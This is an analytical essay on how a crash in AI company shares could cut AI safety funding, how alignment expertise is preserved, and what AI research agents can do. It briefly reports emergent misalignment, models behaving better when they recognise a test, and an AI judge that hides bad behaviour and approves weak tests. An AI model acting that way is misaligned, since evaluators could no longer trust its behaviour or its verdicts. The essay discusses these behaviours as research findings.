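| OpenAI Foundation | Shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025 | OpenAI's value |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Shares worth about $65 billion in November 2026 | Anthropic's value |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in 2025, mostly for AI | Mainly Jaan Tallinn's investments |
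| British and American government institutes | Roughly $100 million a year | Government budgets |

The two largest figures are the value of shares, not yearly grants, and nobody knows what part of them AI safety will receive.

### How much rests on AI shares

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at about $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). The closing price was 17 percent above the IPO price. American share indexes hit seven-month lows the same day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), but one day's gain is no evidence that Anthropic would hold up in a general crash.

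The listing gave donors' earlier pledges a public price. Anthropic has promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. In October, when investors hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, *From Carnegie to Claude* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) valued this gift at around $100 billion. At the first day's closing price, it was worth about $65 billion. The $35 billion difference is far more than the world has ever spent on AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited the gift as one of several choices that cost the company dearly.

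Before the listing, Anthropic shareholders could sell their shares only on limited occasions. Now they can expect to sell on the open market, although insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing. They can therefore move some of their wealth into safer investments before donating it. Until they sell, the size of their donations depends on a share price that changes daily.

It is harder to tell how much of Good Ventures' money is in AI. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Much of Moskovitz's fortune also came from Facebook, now Meta, which has invested heavily in AI. Chen suspects that both men are heavily exposed to AI, which seems likely, but this doesn't establish how much of their money is in it. American foundations have to list their investments in public tax returns, but these usually appear long after the year they cover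 and leave out shares that the donors hold personally.

Good Ventures may be less able to absorb a loss than it was in 2022, when slow spending had left it with plenty in reserve. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, Tuna said that she and Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. Donors who give this fast cannot easily keep their grants steady when their assets shrink.

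Even the organisations that check AI companies' work depend on this money. OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, and Berger said Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Stan concluded in September that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. That fairly describes where the new money would come from, but Coefficient was funding such work long before the present boom.

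### The projection of $40 billion a year

The largest estimate of future giving comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who said in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Berger's figure of roughly $40 billion a year assumes that both listings happen as planned and that donors spend 10 percent of those assets each year. He compared this with four or five Gates Foundations. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Bradley Olson (2026) similarly expected the listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

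Anthropic has met its part of the first condition, although its first-day value was well below what some investors had hoped. The second condition is more doubtful. American private foundations generally have to pay out only about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would reduce $40 billion to less than $20 billion. Many people will put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and usually have no deadline for passing the money on.

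The projection also covers every charitable cause. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fore's *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (2026), so $40 billion would add about 6 percent. The $40 million in Fore's title went to help farmed animals after a popular technology podcast discussed them. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much the new donors would give through Coefficient, since each would decide individually.

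Even 5 percent of the $40 billion total would add $2 billion a year to AI safety funding, about twice what Good Ventures expected to give to AI in 2026. If AI shares then fell by 80 percent and donors kept spending the same proportion of their assets, the $2 billion would fall to $400 million. That would still be a large sum by 2022 standards, but many organisations might already have hired staff in the expectation that the other $1.6 billion would continue.

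### What a crash would do

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could cut funding for AI safety and damage the field's credibility at the same time. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost more than half its value in 2018 and again in 2022. Todd used option prices at the time to estimate a 15 percent chance that it would do so again within a year. A commenter interpreted the option prices differently and estimated about 5 percent.

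Todd thought a crash could happen even if AI kept improving. Investors were already counting on very fast growth, so they might sell if AI revenue failed to double in a year. A recession or higher interest rates could have the same effect.

A slowdown in AI progress could also reduce attention and funding. Daniel Kokotajlo has estimated that the largest training run cost $3 million to $5 million in 2020, and that costs then grew about 300-fold in five years. Another increase of that size would bring the cost of a single run to about $500 billion by 2030, more than he thinks technology companies could afford. If AI has not transformed the economy by then, he expects progress to taper off. Falling costs and more efficient methods could delay the slowdown, but it would disappoint investors who had paid for continued rapid growth.

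Todd expected donors to lose perhaps half their capital, because other shares would probably fall alongside AI shares. People who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists who had believed in a bubble. Governments would feel less urgency, and new laws would be harder to pass. He added that the damage could build on itself, with cancelled projects and hostile coverage lowering morale, and low morale leading to infighting and more hostile coverage.

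He expected the squeeze to be milder than the one in 2023, after FTX collapsed. But he wrote before most of the rise in AI companies' valuations, and the field now expects much more of its money to come from those companies. He also saw a consolation in a crash, which would probably mean that the most dangerous systems were further away.

This consolation depends on what causes the crash. In one scenario in Chen's notes, the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival company. Donors with Anthropic shares would lose as much as in a general crash, but the rest of the industry would carry on and the danger would remain. One person Chen consulted had heard the opposite worry from Anthropic employees, who thought an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. Even donors without AI shares would then have less to give.

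The standard model behind option prices provides a rough check on Claude's estimate of a 10 percent chance of an 80 percent crash within two years. Its main input is volatility, a measure of how much a share price swings. If volatility is 60 percent a year, as Todd assumed for Nvidia, and interest rates are 4 percent, a share has about a 6 percent chance of being at least 80 percent down after exactly two years, and about a 10 percent chance of falling that far at some point during the two years. If volatility is 80 percent, which would be high for such a large company, these chances rise to about 18 and 29 percent.

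Claude's estimate is about what the model gives if AI companies' shares swing as much as Nvidia's did. The model is crude, because real markets crash more often than its bell curve predicts and option prices include a charge for bearing risk. It also describes only one company at a time. A fall of 80 percent in every leading AI company at once would be less likely, but donors with most of their wealth in one company would lose most of it if that company alone fell that far.

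Leicht agrees with Todd about credibility and is more confident than Todd that AI would keep advancing. Policy experts earned trust by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than most people thought, and officials might stop listening if a crash seemed to prove them wrong. He wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, when some policymakers were already asking whether the model was a flop. He advised these experts to keep quiet for a while after a crash and return when interest revived. This might protect their reputations, but they would still need funding in the meantime.

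The campaigner Remmelt Ellen recommends nearly the opposite. In his 2025 essay *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, he argues that a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI companies, because they would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. He wants experienced organisers to prepare a broad movement that includes artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and religious groups.

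Commenters on the essay objected that Google has enough money to survive a crash, and that a larger company could buy a weaker one and keep its researchers. One commenter expected most of the outrage to come from investors, who are used to losing money. Another pointed out that companies can cut research spending quickly, while the data centres they have already built would make computing power cheap. Ellen accepted this point and worried that researchers free of commercial pressure might use cheap computing power to invent more efficient kinds of AI.

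He thought the bubble would most likely burst by 2027. So far the market has risen instead, and Anthropic is now worth about 20 times as much as when he wrote. His argument about what would follow a crash could still be right, but a movement might have to wait a long time for one.

Ellen and Todd reach different conclusions, but both expect people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. Ellen therefore wants to base a campaign on other grievances. If he is right, new laws could follow a crash while alignment researchers still lost their jobs, because such a campaign would mostly need lawyers and organisers.

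### Working out a funder's loss

Suppose a funder holds 60 percent of its assets in AI shares, which then fall by 80 percent. If everything else it owns keeps its value, it loses 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent of its assets. If its other investments fall too, the loss is

loss = s·d + (1−s)·m

Here s is the share of its assets in AI companies, d is the fall in AI shares, and m is the fall in its other investments. With d at 80 percent:

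| Share of assets in AI | Loss if other investments hold steady | Loss if they fall by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 36% |
| 60% | 48% | 58% |
| 90% | 72% | 75% |

A funder with only a fifth of its money in AI could still lose more than a third of all its money in a general crash. Index funds offer only partial protection, because AI companies now make up a large part of the main American share indexes.

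The loss hurts grantees more when the funder was already spending quickly. Suppose the funder with 60 percent in AI starts with $10 billion and gives away $500 million a year, or 5 percent. After a 48 percent loss it has $5.2 billion. Continuing to give $500 million a year would now take 9.6 percent of its assets, and without investment returns the money would last about 10 years instead of 20. If it had been giving $1 billion a year, continuing at that rate would use up the remaining money in just over five years, and most funders would cut their grants well before then.

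### What would cushion the fall

The speed of the boom gives AI safety funding some protection from a crash. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion that December (Fortune, 2025) and $965 billion by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). An 80 percent fall from $1.3 trillion would leave $260 billion, still well above the December 2025 figure. Donors who had based their giving on what they owned in 2025 could carry on much as before. The Public Benefit Fund's shares would then be worth about $13 billion, enough to pay out $650 million a year at 5 percent, though not all of it for AI safety.

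Donors can add to this protection by selling some shares while prices are high. Multi-year grants also give grantees time to look for other support, if the funder has set the cash aside. A promise to donate shares gives much less protection, because if the shares lose 80% of their value, a donor who keeps the promise in full still delivers only a fifth of the expected money.

Government institutes do not depend on share prices for funding, so they could keep employing some experts while philanthropists cut back. But their budgets are small, and a severe recession would put pressure on public spending. The large technology companies could also afford to keep their safety teams, but a company that needed to reassure worried investors might first cut research with no obvious commercial value.

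Cheap computing power would help safety researchers as well as AI companies. Some safety experiments need many expensive chips, so the same grant could pay for more work after a crash. It would help less with salaries, although people might accept lower pay if AI companies had stopped hiring.

How many people lose their jobs will depend mostly on whether organisations hire before the new money arrives. KQED reported that nonprofits were already preparing to grow after Anthropic's listing. If AI shares fell in 2027, an organisation that waits for the money would lose only its plans for growth, but one that hires now on the promise of a donation could have to lay off those people within a year or two.

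## How much of alignment research lives in people, and whether AI can hold it

When an organisation lays off alignment researchers, their papers and code stay online, but the field can lose their tacit knowledge. That loss may be smaller than in weapons design or laser building, because alignment researchers' tools are mostly software, which anyone can copy exactly. AI systems also do some of the research now, so they might keep expertise that used to depend on people.

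### What papers, code and posts preserve

Alignment researchers write a lot down. They post preprints, release code and data, and use public forums to argue about one another's plans and describe failed experiments that a journal would probably not publish.

Some of the reasoning behind the field's funding is public too. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes nearly seven years on a team that examined the foundation's main beliefs about AI. The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the foundation's staff could follow it and either accept it or show where it went wrong, though its members knew most of their audience would never read so closely. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic, but anyone can still check the reports.

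Published work can also be enough to repeat an experiment, although none of the physicists Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. In February 2025 a group led by Owain Evans reported that a language model trained to write insecure code without warning the user began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The group called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers reproduced it within months, using smaller models that anyone can download.

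The published work is less help in finding the next such effect. Evans's group came across emergent misalignment by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. To find out what caused it, they trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but with user requests that said the code was for a computer security class. That copy did not show the same misalignment. Any reader can now rerun this comparison, but the group first had to take the odd result seriously and think of the right comparison.

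### What researchers learn by doing

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored many newcomers, thinks that researchers learn to choose good problems mainly through feedback. A researcher may wait months to find out whether a question was worth asking, so someone working alone gets little practice. Nanda suggests that newcomers predict what their mentor will say about a plan before asking, so that they can correct their judgement in a day.

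Running large experiments also takes knowledge that is hard to find in documents. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong, according to the company's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026). These researchers presumably had the company's code and internal guides but still needed to ask someone.

People who design evaluations have to judge what a model will recognise as a test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic found signs that the model thought it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. An evaluator can follow a published procedure exactly and still get a misleading result if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

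Mentorship programmes provide indirect evidence that some of this skill is tacit. Applicants can read the published papers on their own, but they still compete to spend a few months working with an experienced researcher. They may also want a reference or an introduction to an employer, so the demand for places does not measure how much skill mentors pass on.

Hiring is just as hard to interpret. In a small set of interviews with senior staff at AI safety organisations, mostly in field-building and governance, nearly everyone said or implied that personal connections were the usual way to find managers and operations staff. Employers may rely on connections because a written application reveals little about judgement, or because they prefer people they know. Several interviewees thought an experienced manager from another field could learn enough about AI safety within weeks, although a commenter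 doubted this would work without a lot of individual mentoring. If the interviewees are right, some of the tacit skill these organisations lack is ordinary management experience, which would survive outside the field whatever happened to AI safety funding.

Nobody seems to have studied alignment research the way Collins studied the laser laboratories, so the case for tacit skill rests mostly on testimony from researchers. Like the weapons designers, they have reason to think their own judgement matters.

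### Directions that went quiet

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 roughly shows which kinds of research have lasted. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, important publications and the founding of organisations, and links them to 129 people or organisations and 18 research directions. Each entry has a source and a confidence rating. The compiler also counted preprints that matched keywords for each direction, and separately counted safety papers, including each paper only once.

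The research directions that became less active were mostly the oldest. Macrostrategy, which is broad reasoning about risks to humanity's future, peaked in the mid-2010s. Value learning, which tries to get AI systems to work out what people want, had few new events by 2021. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, has only one event after 2021. That event came in 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley nonprofit where this work began, moved from technical research to communications and policy.

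Foundations and strategy, the family that includes these directions, accounted for about six of nine events in 2005 to 2013 and about five of roughly 82 in 2024 to 2026, not counting grants. Its share fell from 67 percent to 6 percent mainly because other kinds of research grew. The compiler also searched recent years more thoroughly, which makes the periods hard to compare.

Reward modelling trains a model to predict which outputs people will prefer. Its last event in the genealogy is from 2017, but preprints on the subject, including those on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the training method that grew out of it), rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. AI companies adopted the method to train their commercial models. Thousands of engineers can now do this work, and they would keep doing it even if every AI safety grant stopped. Agent foundations, by contrast, has few practitioners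 and no commercial use, so the loss of one employer matters much more.

The written record has grown faster than the workforce. The number of distinct safety papers rose about ninefold, from 427 in 2022 to 3,813 in 2025, while the number of people working in the field nearly tripled. Each person may be writing more, but many of the papers probably come from machine learning researchers and students whom the workforce count leaves out. Either way, experienced people have far more work to judge than in 2022.

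The genealogy also suggests that funding and research rarely came at the same time. Interpretability had 657 preprints in 2025 but only about $1 million in identified grants over the whole period, which is about 37 times the field's average number of papers per dollar. Governance grants grew faster than publications, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Specialist groups had been working on evaluations since 2022, but there were no identified grants for this work before 2024. It then received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025.

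These gaps partly result from how the compiler counted. The interpretability figure leaves out what Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on their own teams, which do much of the leading work. More than two-thirds of the money for evaluations comes from the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. Some of those budgets cover four or five years and pay for other work too.

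The same problem affects the genealogy's claim that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its list has about $339 million from governments and $415 million from philanthropists over the whole period, and the list includes only part of what Open Philanthropy gave. The finding that money and attention can be years apart is more believable, since it fits the early history of evaluations, when people developed the skill before large budgets followed.

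### Closed institutes and dissolved teams

In April 2024, Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the best-known center for macrostrategy research, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005. The institute closed because of decisions by Oxford's philosophy faculty, not a lack of donors. The faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

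Many of FHI's people kept working elsewhere. Its AI governance group had already become an independent organisation, GovAI, in 2021, and GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, went to Google DeepMind. Bostrom set up his own small research organisation. Toby Ord, who wrote about the timing of work on existential risk, joined another AI governance group at Oxford. Owain Evans, whose group found emergent misalignment, had also worked at FHI.

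The field therefore kept much of the institute's senior expertise but lost a place that trained newcomers. FHI ran a two-year programme that paid junior researchers to explore different questions and learn to choose between them. A hiring freeze stopped new people from joining, so the training ended well before the institute closed.

OpenAI's best-known safety team lasted less than a year. The company announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

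Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead a team working on much the same problems, including how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over some of the alignment work, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later. In October 2024 OpenAI also dissolved a team that advised on preparing for AGI. Miles Brundage, who had led that team, later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

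These people are all prominent, so their moves are easy to follow. Nobody has published a full list of where the junior members of these teams went, and they would have found it harder to start an organisation or choose their next employer. The known cases suggest that when a team breaks up during a surge, other employers quickly hire its leaders, but in a lean period there might be no other employer.

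### Skills that outsiders cannot learn from

A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to an AI company may get better at alignment research, because the company has stronger models and far more computing power, but people outside can learn less from their work. So it's hard to say whether Carlsmith's move to Anthropic added to the field's expertise or reduced it. He went there to help design Claude's character, which affects a very large number of users, but he can't discuss an unreleased model with outsiders as freely as he could discuss a public report.

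Outside assessors can see important evidence that they are not allowed to publish. METR had unusually good access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions and list the main evidence it was not allowed to discuss.

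Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding these details, since they could speed up a rival's work. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure which was right. Evaluators elsewhere can read only their conclusions, though they would learn a lot from seeing how the two groups weighed the evidence.

Companies publish some of their safety methods, and Google DeepMind has released interpretability tools that outsiders use. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. If this happens, more people would practise on current models without working for the company that makes them.

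If a company cut its alignment team in a lean period, the researchers could take their skills to another employer, but not its models, data or internal tools. Some of their knowledge would be of little use without those resources.

### Whether old skills are worth keeping

Alignment methods change so fast that some skills may not be worth preserving. For example, many researchers learned in 2023 and 2024 to build sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give the autoencoders lower priority, partly because a much simpler method had done better at detecting harmful requests. Other groups still found uses for them, but someone who had spent a year becoming an expert had good reason to feel disappointed.

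Knowledge of a particular model goes out of date quickly. An evaluator may learn which prompts get past a model's refusals, but the company may replace that model a few months later. Software for running experiments lasts longer but needs constant maintenance. Paying to preserve either through several years of low funding would make little sense.

Knowledge of how to test a method lasts much longer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested popular techniques for highlighting the parts of a picture that an image classifier relies on. When they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, some of the techniques still produced very similar highlights, so those highlights could not have been showing what the classifier had learned.

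Seven years later, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They found that a common automatic score rated features from language models with random weights about as interpretable as features from trained ones. Testing a method where there was nothing to find was still useful, even though the models and methods were completely different.

Training from human feedback has also outlasted several generations of models. In 2017 researchers used it on simulated robots and video games, and five years later OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Leike worked on the 2017 research and later led alignment teams at two language model companies.

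Expertise can lose value by going out of date, even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose 60 percent of an evaluator's skill concerns current models and loses half its value each year, while the other 40 percent keeps its value. After a two-year gap, an evaluator who had forgotten nothing would have only 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4, or 55 percent, of the original skill's value. The proportions are invented, but they illustrate why preventing forgetting can save only part of a field's expertise. The example also suggests that a person who keeps working is worth more than an archive, because that person replaces knowledge as it goes out of date.

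Researchers probably learn the lasting part of their expertise by using methods that later become obsolete. Someone who has watched a promising result disappear after a proper check is likely to be more careful next time. A newcomer could read about the sparse autoencoder episode in an afternoon, but reading about it might not make them as careful.

### What AI agents can already do

If AI systems could do the work themselves, a field might not have to choose which skills to keep. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

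AI agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at about 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that serves models to users.

These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. The figures also describe OpenAI's whole research organisation, so they don't show how well agents do alignment research in particular.

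Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It estimated this share at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the estimate.

OpenAI's agents have already taken over some of the work of fixing broken experiments, which relies on tacit knowledge. OpenAI found that fewer people were coming to the office hours where colleagues used to help, that one team had stopped holding them, and that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main internal support channels. This is good evidence that AI can provide know-how that people used to get from one another. But researchers who ask an agent have fewer conversations with experienced colleagues, and could miss advice they did not know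 to ask for.

People still make most of the research choices. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote between January and August, and people decided which results to pursue. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

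An AI system could preserve expertise that would otherwise be lost when researchers retire or spend time away from the field, and thousands of people could use it at once. But a saved model won't contain information about later models unless someone updates it, and a company can withdraw a model that outside researchers depend on. Researchers can avoid losing access by keeping a copy of a model with downloadable weights, though such a model may be less capable.

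AI agents that do research are also expensive to run at present. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, which few nonprofits could pay for each member of staff. OpenAI does not pay list prices to use its own models, and the same work will probably get cheaper. But a nonprofit that replaced people with agents would still need money when funding is scarce.

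### A proof whose experts were ageing

Mathematicians have worried for decades about losing the knowledge behind the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in more than 500 articles, totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Few people ever understood the whole argument, and most of the surviving specialists are now old.

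The published record was less complete than it looked. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was finished, but one part depended on a long manuscript that its author never completed or published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004, with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. Gorenstein and two colleagues had meanwhile started writing a shorter, more orderly version. He died in 1992, and others are still working on it.

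In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the full proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the project took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

Axiom had to do more than copy the articles. It found many small mistakes, such as errors in tables and missing conditions, and 34 larger problems that it had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument and used a different one.

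This is the best evidence so far that AI can preserve a body of expert knowledge. Future mathematicians can check the proof themselves instead of trusting specialists who have died. But the agents had a lot of help. They worked from a plan and a large collection of papers and books, and Axiom consulted several of the experts whose work the proof depends on, who might not have been available 20 years later.

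A checked proof does not automatically pass on understanding. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, published ten days before Axiom's release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argued that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. They described a team that received AI-written code for a result about packing spheres and found it more trouble to clean up than to start again, though the team used AI for the new version too. Avigad and colleagues also thought that Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem probably had little lasting value, because nobody had seriously doubted the theorem.

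That judgement fits the classification less well, because its length and its old gap gave people better reasons to want it checked. Formal mathematics can also be easier to reuse. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a library of about 16 million lines based on a standard reference work in algebraic geometry. Researchers and AI agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs, and labels link each piece of code to the text mathematicians already know.

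### Why research judgement is a harder case

With Lean, Axiom's agents could reliably tell when an attempt had failed, which alignment researchers can rarely do. If an agent succeeds at a task 46 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95 percent. A perfect checker would identify a successful attempt, so nobody would need to read the rest.

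Now suppose that a person has to judge the attempts. This person accepts all the good ones but also accepts 30 percent of the bad ones. The share of accepted results that are correct is

0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.30) = 74 percent

About a quarter of the accepted results are therefore wrong. Running the agent more often produces more results but doesn't lower that share. Only better judgement lowers it, so people who can recognise a bad result may become more valuable as agents produce more results.

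Even in mathematics, people have to check that the formal statement matches the claim being proved. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends several tests to run before relying on AI-written Lean code. Mathematicians can usually agree on what a theorem means, but alignment researchers still disagree about what would count as showing that a model is honest.

A proof also stays valid, while a safety result may apply only to the model that someone tested. And a language model may behave differently because someone is evaluating it, a problem mathematicians don't have when they study a group of symmetries.

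An AI used to judge alignment research could have the fault that researchers are looking for. If a model has learned to hide bad behaviour, it might also approve a test that fails to detect that behaviour. Researchers can compare the judgments of models from different developers, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Somebody would still need enough skill to notice those mistakes without relying on AI.

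AI may still be capable of research judgement. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave a specially trained system pairs of AI research ideas and asked which would do better on standard benchmarks. For ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4 percent of the time, while human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. Models have improved a lot since then.

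This is some evidence against the idea that experienced researchers have a special instinct for what will work. But the experts were choosing between other people's ideas from short descriptions, and did not have to decide which questions mattered. Wen and colleagues could also score every answer, because each idea already had a benchmark result. Alignment researchers could run a similar test by asking people and AI systems to predict the results of safety experiments before anyone runs them. The test would show whether AI can predict which experiments will work, but not whether a model that passes them all is safe.

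## Measures that keep people and skills through lean periods

As long as alignment research depends on people who can recognise a bad result, the field needs some of those people to stay in practice when money is short. Funders and governments have tried several ways to do this in other fields. Most deal well with one kind of loss but do little about the others.

### A small group kept at work

The best-known success is the neural network research behind today's AI. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. In 2004, when most computer scientists thought they were a dead end, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and several colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed a programme on them to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded body that connects researchers at different universities.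 CIFAR agreed. Hinton led the programme, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, for ten years, according to CIFAR's own account, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024).

The programme was cheap. Hemmadi (2023), in *Rogue to vogue*, puts CIFAR's first commitment at C$2.5 million over five years, or roughly C$33,000 per person per year for a founding group of about 15. The total over ten years was about C$10 million, which suggests that CIFAR increased its support later. Even then it could not have paid everyone's salary. The members had university posts, and CIFAR's money let them keep meeting and teaching.

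The programme's members included Yann LeCun of New York University, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. The programme also ran a summer school of about a week each year, where professors explained new methods, students presented their research, and everyone wrote code together in the afternoons. Sandusky counts 28 participants at the first school, in 2005, while Hemmadi describes early classes of about 15. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, who later helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team. Another, Hugo Larochelle, remembered a reviewer who found his first paper on the subject interesting but rejected it because it used neural networks. For a student getting reviews like that, being among people who took the work seriously probably mattered more than the money.

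In October 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network, and technology companies started hiring. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun later wrote in Nature that researchers brought together by CIFAR had revived interest in deep networks around 2006.

Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, called this misleading. Other researchers had used deep networks for decades, and his group had worked on them since the early 1990s with Swiss, German and European money. In 2010 his group set a record for recognising handwritten digits with a plain network running on graphics chips, which suggested to him that faster hardware mattered more than new algorithms. The next year the group won a contest for recognising traffic signs, making a third as many errors as the nearest rival system, which LeCun had helped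 to build. Schmidhuber wants more credit for himself in this dispute, but the other funders and the earlier results were real.

CIFAR can fairly take credit for keeping one strong group in contact for years and helping it train students, so that experienced people were ready when graphics chips became fast enough. Even without CIFAR, somebody would probably then have shown what neural networks could do. According to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, CIFAR's programmes run for five years and most get at least one renewal. Because this example is a single success picked out afterwards, a fair test would compare all the programmes, including the unsuccessful ones.

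The group stayed together through its unfashionable years, but members began to leave after it succeeded. Google bought the contest winners' company in March 2013, reportedly for US$44 million. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, another early member, left Toronto for Carnegie Mellon University in 2016 and soon joined Apple part-time. Bengio helped found Element AI partly to stop such departures. The company raised US$257 million, more than a hundred times CIFAR's first commitment, and was sold to an American software firm in 2020 for US$228 million.

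A similar group in AI safety would cost more per person, because many alignment researchers work at nonprofits, where no university pays their salary. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year including computing, a group of 15 would cost $4.5 million. That is still a small sum for this field. The group would keep the skills in use and give newcomers somebody to learn from, without anyone having to predict which skill will matter.

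### Regular exercise of unused skills

Some skills go unused even when the experts stay employed. After nuclear testing stopped, American weapons designers mostly assessed old weapons as part of stockpile stewardship. Congress therefore created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in late 2015, which makes staff practise the whole job, from first concept to production.

PolicyRisk's *§6131 Stockpile Responsiveness Program* reproduces a law that requires the government to "continually exercise" every capability needed for nuclear weapons work, and to pass on "knowledge, skills, and direct experience" from one generation of designers and engineers to the next. Staff get that experience by building prototypes, running flight tests and planning how they would certify a design without a nuclear explosion. The law originally required such demonstrations periodically, but in 2025 Congress changed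 this to "continually". Congress also weakened the requirement to shorten the time needed to reach production. The programme now only has to develop technologies with the potential to do so, which makes failure harder to prove.

There is little public evidence of how well the exercises have worked. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists seven warhead modernisation programmes running at once, so many staff now get practice from ordinary work, which makes the effect of the exercises hard to isolate. Without the workforce analysis that GAO recommended, it is also hard to know which skills most need practice.

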